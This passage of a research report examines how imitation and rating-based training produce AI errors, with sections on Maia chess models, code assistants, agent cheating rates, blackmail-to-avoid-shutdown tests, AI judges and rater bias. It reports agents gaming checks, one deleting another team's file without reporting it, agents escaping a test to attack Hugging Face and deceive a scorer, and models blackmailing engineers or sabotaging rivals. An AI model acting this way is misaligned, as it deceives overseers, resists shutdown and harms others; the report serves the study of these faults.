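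Maia always plays the move it considers most likely, so in theory it should play better than the people it copies. The 2020 tests scored prediction rather than games won, but they allow an indirect comparison:

| | Same move as the strongest Leela | Same move as the strongest Stockfish tested |
|---|---|---|
| Human players rated 1900 | 46% | 41% |
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 57% | 42% |
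| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 63% | 46% |

The Maia model trained on 1100-rated players chose the strong engine's move more often than people rated 800 points higher did. Its agreement with Leela may be partly due to their similar design, but the pattern also held with Stockfish. Stockfish matched the moves of 1100-rated people only about 36 percent of the time. Frequent agreement with an engine does not guarantee strong play, because a single blunder can lose an otherwise well-played game. Still, the result is consistent with the small chess models described earlier, one of which played far above the players it had learned from.

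Maia became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at imitating human moves when it searched through possible continuations before choosing. The search presumably steered it away from moves that people play without seeing the consequences.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine models with one that takes both players' ratings as input. This made predictions more consistent across levels. In 27 percent of sampled positions, the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1 percent for the original models. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting but finds the engine's best move at higher ones. A blunder is a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The positions were selected for this pattern, so the collection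 doesn't show how common it is, but it does show that the same model can produce either the blunder or the best move, depending on the rating it is given.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present the latest version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. On 884,049 positions from fast games, it predicted 57.1 percent of moves, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2 and 51.6 percent for the original models. Part of the gain came from giving it the preceding positions as well as the current one. *Matilda* (2026) reports the accuracy of Maia-2 and Maia-3 by player rating, using slower games than those Maia-3 learned from.

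| Players' rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| 2800 and above | 48.5% | 58.0% |

Up to a rating of 2800, stronger players are easier to predict, and the improvement from Maia-2 to Maia-3 is also larger for them. Weak players' moves may be hard to predict because there are many ways to go wrong. If so, even better imitators will be limited in how closely they can copy weak demonstrators, and much of what they fail to copy will be mistakes.

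The habits that players share do carry over. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes a team in which Maia and Leela both recommended moves against Stockfish. These games could reach positions unlike those in Maia's training data. When the two disagreed, Maia's recommendations showed most of the human biases that the researchers examined. There was at least one exception. People tend to overlook or avoid backward moves, but Maia recommended them no less often than Leela did.

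### Insecure code from assistants

The source of a fault is harder to trace in code assistants. Their models learned from public code, in which people leave passwords in source files or insert a user's input directly into a database query. An assistant that does the same may be copying them. But developers also train these models on whether their code passes tests, and those tests seldom check for security flaws, so insecure code can still be rewarded.

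If secure and insecure programs pass equally often, the theory predicts that this training won't change their proportions among working programs. If insecure programs are easier to get working, training makes them more common. The model would then have learned the human habit through imitation, and approval would have strengthened it. Someone who saw only the finished code could not separate the two effects.

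Ouyang and colleagues measured a 4 percent rate of poor or dangerous code for the original GPT-4o, but this figure can't show what causes insecure code because it combines poor code with insecure code. To find the cause, researchers would need to run the same security checks on programs written by people, by the model after imitation alone, and by the model after training on tests.

### How often agents cheat

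AI agents sometimes pass a task's check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models did this. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further scores and describes the method. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

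| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

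In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be explained that way.

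Approval training could explain the gap, since one would expect a model that learned to satisfy a flawed checker to cheat. So could differences in the text the models learned from, their example answers, the quality of their checkers, and any training against cheating. Even models from the same developer can differ widely in how much they cheat, as the three Gemini models show. A developer that used more reinforcement learning with better checkers could end up with less cheating than one that used less reinforcement learning.

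A fairer comparison needs closely related models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a separate set of tasks with tempting shortcuts, found that 13 leading models exploited them at rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. It also compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning against automatic checks, exploited the shortcuts substantially more often. This is better evidence that optimization encourages cheating than any ranking of unrelated models, but it doesn't isolate the effect. V3, unlike R1-Zero, had also learned from example answers, and it had gone through some reinforcement learning too.

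An agent's surroundings can matter as much as its training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most also copied a cheat labeled as rejected. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. The models' training was the same in each comparison, so a cheating rate applies to a model in a particular situation. The agents also imitated one another as they worked, which makes it even harder to attribute their cheating to approval alone.

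Finally, the measured rate of cheating depends on whether the tester recognizes it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that detection usually relies on human inspection or AI judges, and both can be unreliable. Efroni builds known loopholes into the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. This makes the count of those cheats reliable, but an agent may also find a loophole that nobody planted.

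The British government institute AISI also reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs. Because the tasks and models differ, these rates confirm that cheating is widespread but can't confirm Gray Swan's ranking.

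### Who noticed, and how soon

Expert testers sensed the fault in GPT-4o before the update was released, but OpenAI recognized it only afterward. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the reward included ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed to support the update, but not the testers' impressions.

Maia's developers measured its mistakes in the paper that introduced it by comparing its moves with those of people and engines. They could do this without waiting for complaints because the mistakes they expected were already in the players' games. Other researchers later found human biases in Maia's play by starting with a list of biases known in human players. A security scanner can flag familiar mistakes in a code assistant's output immediately, but an attacker may be the first to find an unfamiliar one.

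Outside testers measured the cheating rates in situations they had built to look for cheating. Gray Swan published its results about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In an earlier case, recounted by Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The attack became public when Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

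Maia's errors were the easiest of these to find, partly because it learned by imitation and partly because chess engines can grade every move. Nobody has an equivalent for personal advice. An engine would quickly expose a chess program that had learned to play for spectators' applause, but a model that had learned to give advice by imitating flatterers could be as hard to check as GPT-4o.

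## Experiments on correcting errors with better demonstrations or ratings

OpenAI removed the sycophancy from GPT-4o by restoring the previous version, which also undid any improvements from the update. To remove only the error and keep the rest of an update, a company has to find the error, obtain better demonstrations or ratings, and retrain the model. How much of the error this removes depends on how the model learned it.

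### What a partial correction achieves

Suppose the tax adviser learns that her work contains errors and starts correcting it. If the model imitates her, she rewrites her old answers about home offices, all of which use last year's threshold. If the model learns from her ratings, she looks for drafts that contain the convincing error and changes their ratings from 1.5 to 0. In both cases, she corrects only a share c of these answers or ratings before the developers retrain the model.

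An imitator that samples its answers will then use the old threshold in a fraction 1 − c of its home-office answers. One that gives the most likely answer keeps making the error every time until c passes one half, and then stops. With ratings, a reward model trained on old and new scores for the same kind of draft learns their average, 1.5(1 − c). When she has corrected 40 percent of the scores, the average is 0.9, which is below the score of 1 that right answers receive.

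| Share corrected | Old threshold, sampling imitator | Old threshold, imitator giving the likeliest answer | Convincing error, model trained on ratings (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% | 17% |
| 40% | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | under 0.1% |

(The two columns for imitators count only answers about home offices, and the last column counts all answers.)

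The model trained on ratings responds so strongly because approval optimization makes an output's odds depend exponentially on its rating. Lowering the error's rating by 0.6 at β = 10 divides its odds by e⁶, or about 400, so an error that strong optimization had made common becomes rare.

But the new ratings penalize only the error she found. Suppose 0.1 percent of the starting model's answers contain a second convincing error, which she also rates 1.5. The correction raises this error's share of the trained model's answers from about 4 percent to about 17 percent, because the first error no longer crowds it out. The correction is still well worth making, since right answers rise from 18 to 82 percent. Under imitation, rewriting the home-office answers doesn't make errors about pensions more common, at least if the model copies her well.

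She can correct the second error and have the developers retrain again. If the third error starts at 0.01 percent of answers, it will appear in about 2 percent of the trained model's answers. At a fixed pressure, each round therefore leaves less to repair, but only if the remaining errors are rarer and she doesn't rate them higher. Ten errors at 0.01 percent would together do as much harm as one at 0.1 percent. Raising β to 15 would bring the third error up to about 20 percent.

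When an overseer corrects demonstrations by adding new answers and leaving the old ones in the data, she needs more new answers than old ones before the model's most likely answer changes. Deleting the old answers is much quicker, if someone can find them.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

When several people supply the training data, developers may be able to reduce errors without correcting any by hand. The method that Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, propose trains a language model on labels from many people and estimates at the same time how reliable each person is. It needs to know who gave each label, but not which labels are right. It assumes that the probability of a label is

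e · (the model's predicted probability) + (1 − e) / K,

where K is the number of possible labels and e is the annotator's expertise, from 0 for someone who guesses at random to 1 for a perfect expert. Training adjusts the model and the values of e together, so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. If the model can't predict someone's labels from the questions, that person gets a low e, and their labels have little influence.

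One test used Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labeled as personal attacks or not. The researchers kept the 150 workers who agreed least with the trusted labels and the 150 who agreed most. With one label per comment, a mid-sized model was right 84.7 percent of the time after ordinary training and 92.4 percent with the new method. Across three datasets with annotators of uneven quality, the new method beat the best competing method by an average of 2.9 points. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, it brought no gain. Keeping only the best and worst workers probably makes the method look more useful than it would be with an ordinary group.

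A misconception that many annotators share is harder to handle because it makes their labels predictable. One simulated test comes close to this case. It uses questions about everyday physical tasks, each with two possible answers. One simulated annotator was right 90 percent of the time and the other two only 10 percent, so those two usually gave the same wrong answer. The largest model was right 26 percent of the time after ordinary training, well below chance, and 76 percent of the time with the new method.

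The labels alone can't explain this success, since trusting the two bad annotators would have fitted more of the labels. The model had probably already learned enough about the subject to make the good annotator's labels easier to predict. If it had started with the two bad annotators' misconception, the method could have favored them instead.

The basic method also gives each person a single expertise value. An adviser who is right about everything except home offices would get a high value, and her answers about home offices would count as much as her other answers. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested an extension that estimates a separate value for each task, but the developers would have to know in advance to treat home offices as a separate task.

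### Demonstrations that include the reasons

Showing the right action may not be enough to correct a model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct misbehavior in its Claude models. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged a rival's work or framed someone for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of AI-written demonstrations and measured how often it still misbehaved.

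| Added demonstrations | Misbehavior in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with responses that discuss ethics and values | about 3% |
| More of these (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Every demonstration in the second row showed an assistant that resisted the temptation, yet training on about 10,000 of them removed less than a third of the misbehavior. Adding the reasons for the behavior worked much better. The advice in the last row was the most efficient, even though it looked least like the test. In those conversations, the user has the dilemma and the model only recommends what to do. The quality of the advice also mattered, since the misbehavior rate was 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its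 constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehavior in the test but not in separate automated audits. This can leave developers worse informed, because the test no longer detects a fault that remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had trained on similar dilemmas and almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than later models did. The model trained on advice did better in an older version of the audit.

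These demonstrations corrected a gap in the training rather than a demonstrator's mistake. Kutasov and colleagues trace the fault mainly to earlier safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, without the software tools the model could use in the dilemmas. The remedy therefore resembles DAgger, in which the demonstrator shows what to do in situations the model itself reaches. Adding tool descriptions to the conversations used in reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehavior, even though the tools were of no use for the user's request.

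They also report "similar effects" when they used the same prompts for reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. This is the closest thing here to a comparison of the two schemes, but they give no figures, and neither the demonstrations nor the rewards came from people. The researchers also tried selecting demonstrations with the reward model from Claude's RLHF training, but the result was worse than the 15 percent they got with a different AI judge. They think the reward model was poor at judging how to behave in such situations, which would mean that an evaluator's blind spots can affect demonstrations too.

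A model's earlier training also affects how it responds to a correction. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models generalized from it to different values.

For the helpline, the simplest correction is an answer that gives the new threshold. A better one might add that the threshold can change every year and that the adviser looks it up in the current handbook. A model that imitates the second answer might also be right next year.

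### Retraining a judge that accepts failures

AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing sometimes report success when they have failed. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges catch this. Three people independently labeled each of 1,019 runs, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The 27 judges wrongly accepted a run about three times as often as they wrongly rejected one. Their verdicts depended heavily on the agent's account. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7 percent of verdicts, while showing different screenshots changed only 5 to 7 percent.

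The researchers trained a small judge, Qwen3.5-9B, to make fewer errors, using nearly 100,000 examples of verdicts with reasoning. Stronger AI judges labeled the runs, and the researchers kept only those on which nearly all of these judges agreed. A second stage of training focused on failures that looked like successes. The "hard" runs in the table are 284 cases, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on.

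| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All runs: failures caught | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| All runs: successes recognized | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Hard runs: failures caught | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| Hard runs: successes recognized | 97.7% | 66.3% |

Retraining the judge raised J, the strength of the learning signal from a checker with random errors, from 0.59 to 0.73 on all runs and from 0.12 to 0.24 on the hard ones. An agent should therefore learn faster from the new judge if the judge's remaining errors are random.

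If they do have a pattern, the new judge could be easier to exploit in one respect. Suppose both judges always accept a certain kind of false success, for a reward of 1. A genuine success on a hard task earned an average of 0.98 from the old judge but earns 0.66 from the new one, so the advantage of faking it grows from 0.02 to 0.34. However, fewer kinds of false success still work, so an agent might never find one. It might also learn to succeed in ways the judge recognizes, as the arithmetic models did when their checker rejected answers in English. These figures describe only the judge's verdicts, and finding out which effect is larger would require training agents against both versions.

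Retraining also corrected the judge partly by making it stricter. On three benchmarks by other researchers, it caught more failures where successes were common and recognized slightly fewer successes elsewhere, while the average of its rates for catching failures and recognizing successes stayed about the same. A filter based on agreement among the stronger judges can also miss errors they all share. The best commercial judge caught 69.7 percent of the hard failures, still well above the retrained judge's 57.6 percent.

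Combining judges improved accuracy only slightly. A majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge. At least one judge was right on about 99 percent of the runs, but there was no way to tell from the votes which judge to believe.

### Adjusting the rewards for known error rates

Developers can leave a judge as it is and adjust the rewards instead. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, first measure the judge's false positive rate FP and false negative rate FN on tasks with trusted labels. They then replace each verdict v, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with

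(v − FP) / (1 − FP − FN).

If the judge accepts 20 percent of failures and rejects 10 percent of successes, an accepted run now gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. On average, successes then get 1 and failures get 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

The researchers trained agents separately for three operating systems. Training on the corrected rewards raised the average success rate 12.6 percentage points above that of the untrained agent, and 5.1 points above that of agents trained on the raw verdicts. The correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, so it is not obvious why it should help. Accepted runs still all get the same reward, which is higher than the reward for any rejected run. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes make no difference to this kind of training in expectation, though they can affect its stability in practice. The paper reports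 one success rate for each setup, so some of the gain may also be due to chance.

For the same reason, the formula can't remove an exploitable error. A failure that the judge always accepts earns 1.14, while genuine successes average 1 because the judge rejects some of them. Shapira and colleagues' proposed correction for sycophancy avoids this by lowering the reward for a particular kind of answer, but it requires a way to recognize such answers. Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves, so developers might have to measure them again.

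Correcting an overseer's wrong rejections can also reduce her wrong approvals. When the overseer approves every convincing tax error but rejects 10 percent of right answers at random, about 81 percent of the model's answers at β = 50 are convincing errors. If she stops rejecting right answers, the share falls to 2.8 percent, even though she still approves every convincing error. The benefit is smaller when the model can avoid the rejections on its own. For example, fixing the format-sensitive checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey added less than 3 points to the trained model's score.

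### Errors that more raters would not reveal

Hiring more people helps against random errors in ratings, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe an error that might remain no matter how many raters are hired. They hypothesize that people who rate answers under prolonged stress come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They have no direct evidence of this yet. Studies and news reports have documented such stress mainly among people who screen violent or abusive material, and much less among those who compare chatbot answers.

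Even a small shift of this kind could matter. Suppose raters choose the comforting reply 50 percent of the time normally and 65 percent of the time under stress, and a fifth of ratings come from stressed raters. The comforting reply's overall share of choices then rises from 50 to 53 percent, which adds 0.12 to the reward gap. At β = 10, this multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by 3.3, so a model that would otherwise give the two replies equally often gives the comforting one 77 percent of the time.

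More ratings collected under the same conditions would only measure the 53 percent more precisely, and shared conditions reduce even that gain. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they give only about as much precision as 48 independent raters. The usual check on a reward model is whether it agrees with ratings it did not train on, but this can't detect the shift if the same people supplied both sets of ratings.

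The proposed audit compares the finished model's answers to 200 prompts about grief, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. The hypothesis predicts extra comfort on the distressing topics and none on the neutral ones. A positive result could also have other explanations, such as the company wanting a warmer product. To show that the raters' stress was the cause, an investigator would need records of who rated what and under which conditions, or an experiment that varied those conditions.

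### What discussion and AI advice add

Some evaluations are so difficult that even experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. On the test's 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

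To build the test, ten researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of held-out colleagues 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion matched 68 percent of the time.

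Discussion alone did not produce this improvement. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53 percent before the discussions to 49 percent after. It rose only among strongly held preferences, from 59 to 68 percent, and those made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of that rise. The procedure mostly identified which judgments to keep. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which raised agreement further. Agreement is a weaker standard than correctness, since researchers who share a mistaken view of what makes good research would still agree.

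All the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where the same question had prompted both proposals.

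Such an adviser could contribute little to a verdict. Suppose a researcher is right 77 percent of the time and an AI 60 percent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the researcher is right about 69 percent of the time, so she should never change her verdict just because the AI's differs. When they agree, she is right about 83 percent of the time, so she can at least use the AI's disagreement to choose which verdicts to check again.

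This is weak evidence about easier tasks, or about an AI that gives the evaluator facts and arguments instead of only a preference. For the helpline, an AI that finds the relevant page of the handbook could be very useful even if its opinion about the answer were worthless. TASTE does not measure whether people judge more accurately with such help than without it, which is the proper test of that help.

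### The cost of finding, fixing and retraining

Finding errors reliably takes a lot of human time. Sun and colleagues needed roughly 800 hours to label their 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes each. Baig and colleagues' schedule adds up to about 90 hours of rating and discussion for 92 usable comparisons. In both cases, this time produced only the trusted labels that developers need to tell whether a repair has worked.

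Once someone knows what is wrong, supplying the fix can take much less human effort. AI models wrote the 3 million tokens of advice that Kutasov and colleagues used, as well as the verdicts used to retrain the judge. Retraining can also take little computation, at least for small models. Anthropic has built AI agents that try to repair one measurable fault in a model at a time. Each agent proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, checks the result against safety benchmarks and tries again. Judging fixes by benchmark saves human reviewers' time, but it also makes the benchmark an evaluator that many rounds of optimization could exploit. Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for real-world misbehavior, and it did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

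Retraining on ratings adds an expense because the evaluator has to judge new outputs throughout training. A modest run of 200 updates for a computer-use agent takes 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with their own small judge. Most developers will prefer the cheaper judge, and the agent will then learn from that judge's errors.

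The gains in these experiments can't be ranked because the tasks and models differ, and none of the experiments gave the same people equal time to repair demonstrations and ratings. An example can show how the time would be spent. Suppose the adviser has written 5,000 answers, 500 of them about home offices. A search for "home office" finds nearly all of them. She must rewrite more than 250 to change an imitator that gives the most likely answer, and all 500 to fully correct one that samples its answers.

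If she has instead rated 5,000 drafts, about 100 contain the first convincing error. Correcting 40 of those ratings is enough to cut the error from 81 percent of the model's answers to about 1 percent, and each new rating takes seconds. But the drafts are much harder to find, because a real section of the tax code that doesn't apply to the caller looks like any other citation. A specialist may have to check the drafts one by one.

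The second convincing error appears in only about five of the 5,000 drafts, so a specialist who reads a sample of several hundred will probably miss it. After the developers retrain the model, the error appears in about 170 of every 1,000 answers, and the specialist can hardly overlook it. After each retraining, the helpline would therefore need to pay for another review by someone who recognizes errors that the adviser does not.
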